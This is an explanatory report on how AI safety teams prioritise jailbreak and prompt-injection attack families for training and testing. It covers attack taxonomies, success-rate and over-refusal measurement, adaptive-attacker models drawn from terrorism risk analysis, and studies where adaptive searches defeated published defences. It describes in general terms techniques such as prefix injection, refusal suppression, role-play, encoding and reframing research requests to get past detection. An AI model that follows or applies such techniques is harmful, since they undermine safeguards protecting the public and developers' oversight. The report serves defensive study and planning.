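# How AI safety teams choose which jailbreaks and adversarial attacks to train and test against

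## Jailbreaks, attack families and the choice a safety team faces

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The models in this report are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help making a weapon. People get around these refusals in many ways, such as asking the model to play a character without rules, encoding the request, burying it in a long document, or working up to it over several messages that each look innocent. A developer's safety team can prepare a model for only some of these methods, and it has to choose them before it knows which ones attackers will use.

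*SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines a jailbreak as a short procedure. The attacker takes a harmful request P that the model M would refuse, applies a transformation T, and sends T(P) instead. The model replies with M(T(P)), and a judge, usually another model, decides whether the reply fulfils P. The judge compares the reply with P rather than T(P), because the transformation can change the wording so much that it no longer shows the intent. In these terms, an attack family is a group of transformations that work by the same mechanism, such as role-play or encoding.

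Prompt injection is a related problem in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads while working for someone else, such as a web page, an e-mail or a software tool's output. The user is usually the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. The aims differ too. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) sorted the attacks in 932 research papers into 507 types. Of the 49 types that rely on hidden instructions, 45 served to hijack a system or its tools.

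Usage is not settled, though. MLCommons, an association that publishes AI benchmarks (standard tests), treats a jailbreak as a type of prompt injection that aims only to evade safety rules. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) adopts that definition for MLCommons but does not cover hidden instructions. The narrower sense of prompt injection is more useful for planning because a model needs different training to distrust a document than to refuse a user.

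Developers have two main responses to jailbreaks. One is safety training, which changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model first learns to predict text from a huge corpus. Developers then train it on people's preferences between possible replies, so that it favours helpful answers to ordinary requests and refusals of harmful ones. To prepare the model for jailbreaks, a team adds disguised harmful requests to the training data, along with the replies the team wants.

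The other response is a safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks those it judges dangerous. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, safety training adds little computation to each answer, but a developer has to repeat it for every model. Defences outside the model's weights avoid the retraining but often need extra computation on each query. Classifiers also learn from examples, so a team that uses one still has to choose which attacks to include.

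### Attack success rate and over-refusal

The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that produce the prohibited behaviour under a stated test and judge. The usual side effect of stronger safety training is over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests.

In a hypothetical test, a team sends a model 200 jailbreak attempts and 1,000 ordinary harmless requests. The judge counts 30 successful jailbreaks, an ASR of 15%, and the model refuses 20 of the harmless requests, an over-refusal rate of 2%. After a round of safety training, the ASR falls to 5% and over-refusal rises to 6%. If the service receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are jailbreak attempts, the new model stops 100 more attacks a day and refuses about 40,000 more harmless requests. A team worried about weapons instructions might accept that trade, but one worried about rude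 jokes would not.

A model's attack success rate (ASR) depends heavily on the test and judge used to measure it. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who tries 20 times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The same model therefore has an ASR of 5% if the tester counts single attempts, or about 64% if the tester counts attackers who each try 20 times. *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) lists mixing single-trial and many-trial attacks as a common fault in safety tests, along with neglecting the trade-off against over-refusal.

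Results also depend on the length of the conversation. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report by the security vendor Cisco, tested 15 closed models with 30,090 single-message prompts and 6,986 multi-message attacks, and the two tests ranked the models differently. An ASR also needs a baseline, because a weakly defended model may answer some harmful requests even when they are undisguised. The MLCommons tests therefore measure each system first on plain harmful requests and then under attack.

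### The decision

There are many more attacks than a safety team can train and test against. Somebody has to write or generate the attack examples and check them, each training run takes computing power and delays a release, and skilled testers are scarce. Iyer and colleagues extracted 6,366 mentions of attacks from the papers they studied, and 2,521 distinct attacks remained after they merged duplicates. They estimate that in recent periods roughly a fifth of newly reported attacks were new in kind.

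The team would like to know how often people will use each attack family, how much harm it will let them do, and how much training on it will improve the model, but the team knows none of this in advance. A family can also rank high on one measure and low on another. A crude role-play prompt may appear constantly in the logs and almost never work, while a rare technique may work well for the few people able to use it. Past use is an even weaker guide when attackers change methods after a defence blocks them. In *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, a survey of 43 jailbreak methods, Zhou, Sun and Meng criticise developers for allocating safety resources without a clear plan based on risk.

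Choosing which attack families to train on is a separate decision from choosing which to test on. A family belongs in the training data if training on it makes the released model safer, against that family or others. It belongs in the test if the team would learn something new from the result, especially about how the model handles attacks it wasn't trained on. When the test repeats the families in the training data, a low ASR may mean only that the model has learned to recognise those prompts. Teams that want to measure more than that keep some families out of training, as stand-ins for unknown attacks. The downside is that the model they test has had no training on those held-out families. If they later add one to the training data, they need a new held-out family for the next test.

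Public benchmarks cover only some of the attacks a team might test. Iyer and colleagues sorted attacks into a grid of four targets by six techniques and mapped HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo onto it. Together the three benchmarks covered at most 6 of the 24 cells (25%). None of them served as a check on another's coverage, since HarmBench tests jailbreaks and the other two test prompt injection. The low total is less of a problem for a team concerned only with jailbreaks, because many of the empty cells involve other targets, such as making a service slow or expensive to run. In the row for bypassing safety rules, HarmBench covers four of the six techniques, two of them only in part.

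MLCommons does not publish the attack strings in version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark. It says this is to prevent misuse, but withholding the strings also keeps them out of developers' training data, which helps the benchmark stay useful as a test.

### Three ways to draw up families

A team has to define the attack families before it can divide a budget among them. Researchers have grouped jailbreaks by why they work, by the manipulation people use in conversation, and by how a single prompt alters the request, and each grouping serves a different purpose.

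**By cause.** In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei and colleagues traced successful attacks to two failures of safety training. One, which they called competing objectives, occurs when an attacker sets a model's training to follow instructions against its training to be safe. In prefix injection, the attacker tells the model to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase. The model complies because the instruction looks harmless and training has penalised it for refusing harmless instructions. The opening phrase then makes a refusal an unlikely continuation. Refusal suppression exploits the same conflict by instructing the model not to refuse.

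The other failure is mismatched generalisation. A model's first stage of training covers far more kinds of text than its safety training. The model may therefore understand a request in a rare language or an unusual encoding but have been trained on few or no examples of refusing such requests.

Peláez-González and colleagues add a third cause, lack of robustness, for areas where safety training included harmful requests but too few for the training to hold up when the wording changes slightly. They also add a category for mixed attacks, which draw on at least two of the causes.

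Explaining attacks by their cause helps a safety team choose a remedy. Zhou and colleagues take this furthest, sorting attacks by four weaknesses and matching each weakness to defences. For gaps in the training data, they suggest adding safety examples in more languages and domains. For human social habits that the model has picked up from text, they suggest training on role-play and appeals to authority. The other two weaknesses arise while the model is running. Long inputs dilute its attention, and each word it produces depends on the words before it. For these, they propose splitting up the input and checking the output as it forms. The drawback of this approach is that nobody can tell from a prompt why it works. Peláez-González and colleagues describe competing objectives and mismatched generalisation as a leading hypothesis, and say that researchers still understand poorly why particular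 attacks succeed.

*Guarding the Guardrails*, which Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, sorts attacks by how they manipulate the model in conversation. The researchers built their scheme from earlier taxonomies and a red-teaming challenge, in which people attack a system on purpose to find its faults. Forty-eight participants from a master's course in Rome each had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a small Italian and English model. They worked mostly in Italian on nine tasks, such as eliciting harmful information or a secret word. Of the 1,364 dialogues they produced, 185 succeeded, an attack success rate of 13.6%. The researchers then labelled every dialogue by hand with the techniques it contained.

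| Family | How it works | Dialogues | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fictional scenarios | Gives the model a role, or wraps the request in a story or a respectable purpose | 696 | 15.1% |
| Goal conflict | Sets the model a second goal that clashes with safety | 624 | 11.9% |
| Cognitive overload | Distracts the model with long, split or complicated tasks | 289 | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | Uses argument, emotion, urgency or threats | 250 | 14.4% |
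| Data poisoning | Fills the conversation with false premises, bad examples or gradual escalation | 198 | 17.2% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | Changes the surface of the text by misspelling, encoding or rewording | 139 | 9.4% |
| Privilege escalation | Claims special authority or an unlocked mode | 100 | 11.0% |

Data poisoning here means that the attacker corrupts the conversation, whereas in most of the security literature the term means corrupting the data a model learns from.

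The ranking is a weak guide to priorities. The gaps between families are small, and the privilege-escalation figure is based on 11 successes. One of the nine tasks had a success rate of 48%, so a family that participants happened to use on that task would look stronger than it is. People used no technique in another 110 dialogues, and 7 of those succeeded, a baseline of 6.4%.

The scheme is more useful for describing and detecting attacks. When Giarrusso and colleagues gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 successful dialogues, it recognised 60 of them as jailbreak attempts without the taxonomy and 71 with it. GPT-5 was much worse at naming the techniques. Even with the taxonomy in its instructions, it identified on average only 26% of the correct family labels, so a team that used it this way to count families would miss most of the labels.

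**By what the prompt does to the request.** Maple and colleagues wrote version 0.7 of the MLCommons taxonomy so that a benchmark's makers could explain to an auditor what they had tested and what they had left out. It covers only attacks that fit in a single message, and it has four families:

- *Perturbation* changes the wording or spelling and keeps the meaning.
- *Encoding abuse* hides the request in another representation, such as Base64 (a standard way of writing data as letters and digits) or invisible characters.
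- *Overt carriers* openly override the rules or assign a persona.
- *Composition and ordering* relies on how the parts of a message fit together, for instance a harmful core inside a harmless frame.

These divide into eight categories and seventeen narrower types, called leaves. The main rule is that each prompt belongs to exactly one leaf. Maple and colleagues drafted the tree from existing knowledge, placed real attacks on it, and split or merged branches until each attack had one place and each leaf had at least one real example. If a prompt could fall under two leaves, the one it was counted under would depend on who labelled it, and a model could seem to improve from one year to the next because the mix of attacks had changed.

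The rule excludes prompts that combine techniques when none clearly dominates. The taxonomy also leaves out conversations of several messages, attacks in other languages and hidden instructions. MLCommons stresses that version 0.7 is not a benchmark. Maple and colleagues withheld comparative scores because they had not yet checked how the judge's errors vary across kinds of attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) keeps the taxonomy unchanged and includes attacks from all eight categories, though not from every leaf.

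The schemes also differ in how they classify attacks found by automated search. Maple and colleagues sort them into their families by the text the search produces or the way it builds a prompt. Giarrusso and colleagues put them in a separate category, "automatic attacks", which had the highest ASR in the challenge, 23.5% of 51 dialogues. Iyer and colleagues treat search as a way of discovering attacks and classify the resulting prompt by its own mechanism. A team that copies one scheme's list of families may therefore include or omit a budget line for automated attacks without having decided whether it should have one.

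### How the grouping changes the priorities

Some prompts ask the model to play a character and also contain encoded text. Giarrusso and colleagues would give such a prompt both labels, while the MLCommons rule classifies it by its dominant mechanism and excludes it if neither dominates. If attacks are grouped by cause, the prompt may exploit both failures at once, because the role makes obedience conflict with safety and the encoding makes the request unlike the safety examples. Peláez-González and colleagues would then class it as a mixed attack. *JailBound* (2026) also has a separate category for compositional or hybrid attacks.

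In a hypothetical log of 1,000 jailbreak attempts, 300 use role-play alone, and 10% of those succeed. Another 220 use encoding alone, and 5% succeed, while 280 use both, and 30% succeed. The remaining 200 use neither. The table shows the count and ASR that each rule gives for this log.

| Where the combined prompts go | Role-play | Encoding | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under role-play | 580 (19.7%) | 220 (5.0%) | none |
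| Under encoding | 300 (10.0%) | 500 (19.0%) | none |
| In their own family | 300 (10.0%) | 220 (5.0%) | 280 (30.0%) |
| Under both labels | 580 (19.7%) | 500 (19.0%) | none |

For the same attacks and the same model, a team that divides its training examples in proportion to the counts would give encoding 22% of them under the first rule and 50% under the second. If it prioritizes by ASR instead, the most urgent family is role-play, encoding or the combination, depending on the row.

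Giving the combination its own family looks best in this example because it exposes the 30%. That result fits the hypothesis in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) that techniques a model resists one at a time can get through together. But the number of possible combinations grows quickly, and most would have too few examples to measure. A team can avoid committing to one counting rule by recording every component technique in each prompt and computing the totals afterwards under more than one rule. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, similarly treats a jailbreak as an assembly of "primitives".

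Combined prompts are common enough for this to matter in practice. In the Rome challenge, the seven families account for 2,296 labels on 1,364 dialogues, so adding up the families counts many dialogues more than once. Counts made under one taxonomy also can't be carried over directly to another, because taxonomies group prompts differently. *SoK: PIAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of prompt-injection techniques, matches its own families to those of MLCommons. Its overt carriers family is spread over three MLCommons families, and its composition and ordering family over four.

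### Families that are too broad or too narrow

A broad family hides gaps because its ASR is an average. An encoding family might have 1,000 test prompts, with 900 in Base64 and 100 in a language with little training data. If 9 of the Base64 prompts and 41 of the others succeed, the family's ASR is only 5%, even though the model fails on 41% of the prompts in that language. Training data can have similar gaps, since a team may fill its encoding quota with Base64 alone because it is easy to generate. Even in a taxonomy of 507 types, Iyer and colleagues found 60 that had each become a catch-all for ten or more distinct techniques. The largest, for altered images, held 126.

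Defining families too narrowly causes the opposite problem. The best-known automated attack, GCG, searches for a string of characters that makes a model less likely to refuse a request when added to it. Iyer and colleagues found it under 29 names across 376 papers. A team that treated each name as a family would collect the same training data many times and believe it had covered many kinds of attack.

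Narrow families also encourage the model to overfit to specific wording. If every example in a family has the same persona and nearly the same sentences, the model can lower its training error by refusing whenever those sentences appear. An attacker can then get past it by changing the sentences, and a harmless user who writes something similar gets a refusal. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* describes safety training in general as prone to this kind of overfitting because it uses limited data. Maple and colleagues guard against a similar problem in testing by writing several variants of each mechanism.

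For training, it is best to put two attacks in separate families when training a model on one doesn't help it resist the other. Giarrusso et al. and Maple et al. instead grouped attacks by features that a person can see in the text. Two prompts that look alike to a person may still need separate training, and training on one prompt may be enough to cover another that looks quite different.

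## Attackers who adapt and threats that do not

When a team trains a model to resist an attack family, some of the people who used that family give up and others try something else. The value of the training depends on how many do each. An adaptive attacker is a person or system that changes its attack in response to the defence, while a non-adaptive threat is a source of harmful inputs whose behaviour does not depend on the defence.

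Ordinary users who stumble on a weakness are non-adaptive. Without trying to bypass any safeguards, someone writing a crime novel might get details that the developer wanted the model to withhold. After a fix, this person gets a refusal. Other people try to bypass the safeguards but only copy prompts from a public list, and have nothing else to try when those fail. A fixed automated tool sends the same altered requests to every model. A team can forecast this traffic from its logs because a new defence changes how many requests succeed but not which requests people send.

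Communities that share prompts are harder to classify because the group adapts even if most members only copy. When a popular prompt stops working, somebody posts a repaired version and the others switch to it. How much this matters depends on how often the safety team updates its defences. A group that takes three weeks to repair a prompt is close to a fixed threat for a team that updates every few days, but not for one that retrains twice a year. The most adaptive attackers are skilled people who probe a single target, study its refusals and keep changing their approach until something works.

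An attacker can adapt without using a dynamic attack, which is one revised through repeated queries to the target. Someone with 50 static prompts, which are fixed before they are sent, can move to the next prompt when one fails or try the same prompt on another provider's model. A benchmark that excludes dynamic attacks, such as FAR.AI's leaderboard, can therefore still help a team learn something about adaptive attackers who choose among known prompts.

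### How switching changes the best plan

In a hypothetical example, 100 people each make one jailbreak attempt on a service. Ninety use attack family A and ten use family B, and each family has an ASR of 20%, so 20 attempts succeed. The safety team has the budget for one of two plans. Training only on A cuts A's ASR to 2% and leaves B's at 20%. Splitting the training evenly cuts both to 8%.

If people keep using the same families, training only on A leaves 3.8 expected successes (1.8 from A and 2 from B), while the even split leaves 8. If everyone instead switches to the family the model resists less well, training only on A leaves 20 expected successes, as many as before the training, because all 100 attempts use B. The even split still leaves 8 because the model resists both families equally well.

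| Share of attackers who move to the weaker family | Successes after training only on A | Successes after an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.8 | 8 |
| 10% | 5.4 | 8 |
| 26% | 8.0 | 8 |
| 50% | 11.9 | 8 |
| 100% | 20.0 | 8 |

If a share *s* of attackers choose the weakest family and the rest do as before, the overall ASR is

(1 − *s*) × average ASR + *s* × highest ASR,

where the average is weighted by past use. Training only on A gives an average of 3.8% and a highest ASR of 20%. The overall figure is then 3.8% + 16.2% × *s*, which reaches 8% when *s* is about 26%, or about 23 of the 90 people who used A.

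The break-even point depends on what the training achieves. If an even split cut both families' success rates only to 12%, it would be the better plan only if more than about half of the attackers switched. If training only on A also cut B's success rate to 8%, it would leave 2.6 successes if no attackers switched and 8 if they all did, so the team would have no reason to split.

Not everyone who switches from family A to family B needs to be skilled. If one person finds that B still works and posts a prompt, many people who used to copy prompts from A can copy that one instead.

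### The same argument in terrorism risk analysis

Terrorism analysts worked through this problem before chatbots appeared. They commonly ranked threats with the formula "risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence", where threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the damage if it does. The equivalent for jailbreaks would be prevalence × attack success rate × harm. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, argued that methods based on this formula can misdirect resources.

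In the two-family example, if the families are equally harmful, A scores nine times as high as B. A team that ranks families this way would put its whole budget into A. The formula treats prevalence as fixed, so it leaves out the fact that B will become more common as a result. SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* reports that Cox favoured two-level models, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses a defence accordingly.

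The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, made a similar criticism in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). The department had ranked 28 biological agents partly by asking experts for the probability of each choice a terrorist might make. The council's committee said it was inappropriate to rely only on such estimates for an intelligent adversary. It wanted the analysis to calculate these probabilities instead. Experts would still supply information about what terrorists want and can do, and a model would work out which attack best served those aims after each change in the defence. The committee advised the department not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected the faults.

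Five of the committee's members illustrated the point with the attacks of September 11, 2001, in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They argued that experts would have given small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center and to the choice of planes, and that multiplying the two would have made the risk look insignificant. But any fully specified plot has a small probability, and an analyst can still get the total risk right by adding up all the plots. A stronger argument for their position is that the estimates stay the same when protecting one target makes another more attractive.

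*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an example in which the best defence depends on what the attacker can find out. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. Without any defence, a successful attack of either type would kill 1 million people. The defender can spend the whole budget on one type, which cuts the deaths from that type to 100,000, or split the budget, which cuts the deaths from either type to 200,000. An analyst who expects the attacker to choose the attack more likely to succeed would spend the whole budget on defending against B.

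If the attacker can learn in advance whether B will work, there is a 40% chance that it won't and the attacker will try A instead. Defending only against B then saves an average of 540,000 lives, while splitting the budget between A and B saves 576,000. If the attacker's research were too weak to change the choice, every attack would use B. Defending only against B would still save 540,000 lives, but splitting the budget would save only 480,000.

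Anyone with access to a chatbot can do this kind of research in seconds by sending a prompt and reading the reply. Persistent jailbreakers therefore fit the version of the example in which splitting is better. People who send one copied prompt and leave do no research, so the defender can rely on past behaviour against them.

### Defending without knowing what the attacker wants

Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007), in *Choosing What to Protect*, considered a defender who doesn't know which target the attacker values most. The attacker sees the defences and picks one target. A successful attack on target *i* is worth *aᵢ* to the attacker and costs the defender *dᵢ*, and it succeeds with probability *pᵢ*, which the defender can lower by spending money. The attacker chooses whichever target has the larger *aᵢpᵢ*. With two targets, the defender's expected loss is

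Pr(*a₁p₁* > *a₂p₂*) × *p₁d₁* + Pr(*a₂p₂* > *a₁p₁*) × *p₂d₂*.

Bier (2005), in an earlier report with the same title, says the model's targets can also stand for different types of attack on one place. For jailbreaks, *pᵢ* would be the ASR of a family, *dᵢ* the harm from a success, and *aᵢ* the value of that success to the attacker.

Lowering *p₁* makes an attack on target 1 less likely to succeed, but it also makes the attacker more likely to choose target 2. Past a certain point, extra protection for target 1 does more harm than good. Bier finds cases where the defender would do better to throw money away than to spend it on a target that is already well protected. A safety team wouldn't deliberately weaken a model against role-play for this reason, but it should stop adding role-play examples once attackers can succeed more easily with another family of attacks.

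The model also covers cases with very many targets. If the targets look alike to the defender and each costs about the same to protect, the chance of an attack on any one of them eventually becomes too small to justify protecting it. Bier suggests that the defender may then do better to raise the cost of attacking any target. For jailbreaks, that favours measures that don't depend on recognising a particular family of attacks, such as screening the model's outputs for dangerous content or closing the accounts of people who repeatedly ask for it.

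### How well the argument fits jailbreaks

Bier's attacker gets only one attack, but a jailbreaker who fails with one family can try another a minute later. Suppose all 100 people in the two-family example try each family once. If the team trains only on A, each person has a 1 − 0.98 × 0.80 = 21.6% chance of at least one success. If the team splits training evenly, the chance is 1 − 0.92² = 15.4%. Splitting is still better, but by about 6 percentage points instead of the 12 in the original example with full switching.

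Switching also takes effort, which the example ignores. Copying a new prompt takes little skill, but leading a model toward a harmful answer over ten messages takes time and some sense of how it responds. Bier represents such obstacles with an opportunity cost, *K*. The attacker goes ahead only if *aᵢpᵢ* is greater than *K*, so a defender can prevent some attacks altogether by lowering the chance of success or raising *K*.

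Attackers also risk losing their accounts. Suppose each failed attempt carries a 10% risk that the provider closes the account, and an attacker has only one account. If attempts are independent, an attacker using a family with a 20% ASR has a 71% chance of succeeding before the account is closed. The chance is 47% at an ASR of 8% and 17% at an ASR of 2%. Without account closures, the attacker could keep trying until they succeeded at any of these rates. The threat of a ban therefore makes reductions in ASR more valuable against persistent attackers, and makes experimenting with unfamiliar families riskier.

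An attacker who risks losing an account may be able to open more. They can also practise on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately, with no account to lose. That practice is useful only if the attack also works on the intended target.

The better plan can change if attackers can switch to another provider. Suppose a rival offers an equally capable model with an ASR of 20% for both families, and the share *s* of attackers who switch always choose the weakest option across the two companies. Training only on A still leaves 3.8 + 16.2*s* successes across both services. The even split now leaves 8 + 12*s*, because attackers who switch can go to the rival and succeed 20% of the time instead of 8%. Training only on A is therefore better unless every attacker switches, in which case both plans leave 20 successes.

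Splitting the budget across attack families protects against switching only if the attacker's best remaining option is the family the team defends least well. This is most likely for the developer of the most capable model, because an attacker who needs that model's abilities can't get the same help from a weaker one. It is also likely in prompt injection, because the attacker has to target whichever system the victim uses.

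A company that looks only at its own logs would count every attacker who leaves as a success. Bier describes the same problem in other industries. For example, the US Postal Service may have moved some of the risk to private carriers such as Federal Express when it made its mail more secure. Bier also shows that separate defenders can spend too much on security because each benefits from pushing attackers toward the others. AI companies may instead have an incentive to spend too little, because much of the harm from a jailbreak falls on people outside the company.

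### Tests with adaptive attackers

Fixed tests can make a defence look much stronger than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported ASRs near zero. They chose an attack method suited to each defence. In most of these attacks, a program repeatedly proposed prompts, scored the target's responses, and used the best attempts to produce new ones. The ASR rose above 90% for most of the defences.

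The defences included instructions added to the prompt, separate filters, and models trained on examples of attacks. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, had a reported ASR of 2% on the fixed attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark, and the adaptive search raised it to 96%. Circuit Breakers, which trains models against jailbreaks, had an ASR of 100% on HarmBench. PIGuard, a filter, did somewhat better, with an ASR of 71%. Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed set of attacks does not generalise well enough to stop an attacker who adapts.

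An attacker doesn't always need to know how a defence works to beat it. MELON, a defence against prompt injection, checks a model's actions by running the model a second time with a different request. A search for attacks against MELON succeeded 76% of the time without any information about this mechanism, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew the details.

A fixed test can also make a model with no added defence look more robust than it is. On GPT-5 Mini, AgentDojo's standard attack had a 0% success rate, but the search succeeded in 75% of cases, with a limit of 800 queries per case. Across the combinations of models and defences, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, counting only the cases where the search succeeded.

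These results need some care when applied to jailbreaks, because only two of the twelve defences, Circuit Breakers and RPO, were tested against them. The other ten were tested against prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues also deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power, because they wanted to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. An ASR of 96% under those conditions does not predict how often attacks will succeed against a public service.

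The same study included a competition with more than 500 participants and cash prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Individual submissions failed far more often, with no more than 2.4% succeeding in any of the reported challenges against versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini.

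A safety team could therefore see a very low attack success rate in its logs while a determined group could still find an attack that works. If the members who find it share it, the others can skip most of the work.

Google DeepMind found a similar gap between fixed and adaptive tests on its own models. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied prompt injections that use an e-mail or calendar entry to make Gemini reveal a user's private information. The researchers used automated searches to find attacks, then trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of those attacks paired with safe responses. When they replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the ASR fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5.

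Shi and colleagues then ran new searches against Gemini 2.5 itself. The strongest reached an attack success rate of 53.6% in the e-mail test and 94.6% in the calendar test. The replayed prompts involved other tools, so these figures don't measure exactly how much the attacks gained by adapting. The team still says that without the new searches it would have overestimated the model's robustness.

The calendar results closely resemble the two-family example:

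| Search method | ASR on Gemini 2.0 | ASR on Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Search, which adds random-looking text | 98.6% | 0% |
| Actor-Critic, which rewrites the attack using a second model's criticism | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| TAP, which explores many rewordings | 100% | 94.6% |

The training almost eliminated one kind of attack but left another nearly as effective as before. If attackers used the three methods equally often and never switched, the average ASR would have fallen from about 98% to 51%. For an attacker who could choose the most effective method, the ASR fell only from 100% to 94.6%.

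However, adaptive attacks sometimes do worse than existing ones. Shi and colleagues also compared three search methods against eight defences added to Gemini 2.0. In 16 of the 24 combinations, attacks developed against the defended model did at least as well as those developed against the undefended one. In the other eight, they did worse, possibly because the defence gave the search misleading feedback without making the model secure. A team that tests only with adaptive attacks could miss older attacks that still work, so it needs to run both.

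The two studies set slightly different standards for an adaptive test. Shi and colleagues mainly require that the search run against the defended model. Nasr and colleagues also expect the attacker to adjust the method to the defence and spend considerable resources on it. Under this stricter definition, running a standard search tool with its default settings would not count, even though the tool revises every prompt. A team that reports an "adaptive" ASR should therefore say what the attacker could change and how many queries it could make.

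### Attackers who make little effort

A reasonable objection to these tests is that many real misusers try a prompt or two and stop. Nasr and colleagues partly agree. They describe filters as useful against unsophisticated and opportunistic attacks, even though their own adaptive methods got past every filter they tested. They also note that participants in open competitions range from highly skilled to largely inexperienced.

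Shi and colleagues deliberately left out rate limits, monitoring and the other safeguards around the public version of Gemini. Their TAP search used 2,160 queries to find its best attack on Gemini 2.5 in the calendar test. A provider has a fair chance of noticing someone who sends thousands of similar harmful requests from one account. For attackers who copy old prompts, the attack success rate (ASR) on replayed attacks is the better guide, and training on the most common families may be the best use of the budget.

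The main weakness in this objection is that effort and harm are probably related. A person who wants to cause serious damage has more reason to persist than one who wants a rude joke. In the two-family example, suppose only 5 of the 100 attackers switch, but each of their successes does 20 times as much harm as anyone else's. Training only on A leaves an expected harm of 95 × 3.8% + 5 × 20% × 20, about 23.6 units. An even split leaves 95 × 8% + 5 × 8% × 20 = 15.6 units. Splitting is better even though far fewer than 26% of attackers switch, because the five who do account for just over half of the potential harm.

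Attackers who make little effort today may make more later. Shi and colleagues spent less than $10 to create a highly successful attack on an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash, and other people can then use such an attack without having to search for it themselves.

A plan can assume that some attackers adapt and others don't. Shan and Zhuang (2013) modelled such a mix in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, because many earlier models had assumed that terrorists were fully strategic. A safety team could do the equivalent by estimating the share of attackers who adapt for each type of harm. The share may be small for insults and large for weapons instructions, and a single figure for the whole service would mostly reflect the most common requests.

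## Measuring and forecasting which attacks people use

To plan for a mix of attackers, a safety team needs to know the current prevalence of each attack family, which is the family's share of real attack attempts over a stated period. The team also needs to forecast each family's prevalence once the newly trained model is in use.

Prevalence depends on what the team counts. One automated tool can send 10,000 requests in an afternoon, and a count of attempts would then mostly reflect that tool. A count of accounts gives the tool the same weight as a person who tried once. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had banned for cyber misuse. Lateral movement, or spreading from one computer to others inside a network, appeared in 6.5% of the accounts but made up 0.7% of the recorded activity. Counting attempts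 is better for traffic from copied prompts, because each attempt is another chance of harm, while counting accounts is better for estimating how many people might switch to another attack family.

### Logs and threat reports

A provider's logs are the closest record of real use, and they include failed attempts. But logs contain only text, so the provider has to recognise each attempt and then sort it into a family of attacks. GPT-5 found only about a quarter of the correct family labels in the Rome challenge. A team that finds attempts by searching for refusals has a worse problem, because it misses the attempts that worked.

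AI developers have few records of some traffic. Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell* describes a reseller that passed biologists' requests to Claude from a country where Anthropic offers no service. The reseller used a channel on which Anthropic retained no data. It also automatically sent any request Claude refused to a competitor's model with looser safeguards, so even a complete log at Anthropic would have shown only the refusal.

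That case comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a collection of case studies from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic warns that the cases "aren't typical misuse", since it picked the most notable and novel ones. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, it finds cases through its detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources, so the collection also leaves out any misuse that these sources miss. Anthropic's 2025 report of the same name also presents selected examples, including an extortion operation and a criminal with basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. Readers could learn very little about prevalence by counting the cases in either report.

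The reports are more useful for learning how persistent people behave. After Anthropic banned the reseller's accounts, the operator returned with new identities within days. Within weeks Claude was again helping to edit write-ups of the same virus research, but the write-ups now described the changes to the virus as a loss of function instead of a gain. The Tribune's *Spying, bioweapons, surveillance* also mentions users who tried to conceal the purpose of their research. Giarrusso and colleagues would group this tactic with other attacks that present a request as having a respectable purpose. A detector built to find encoded text or well-known role-play prompts would miss it.

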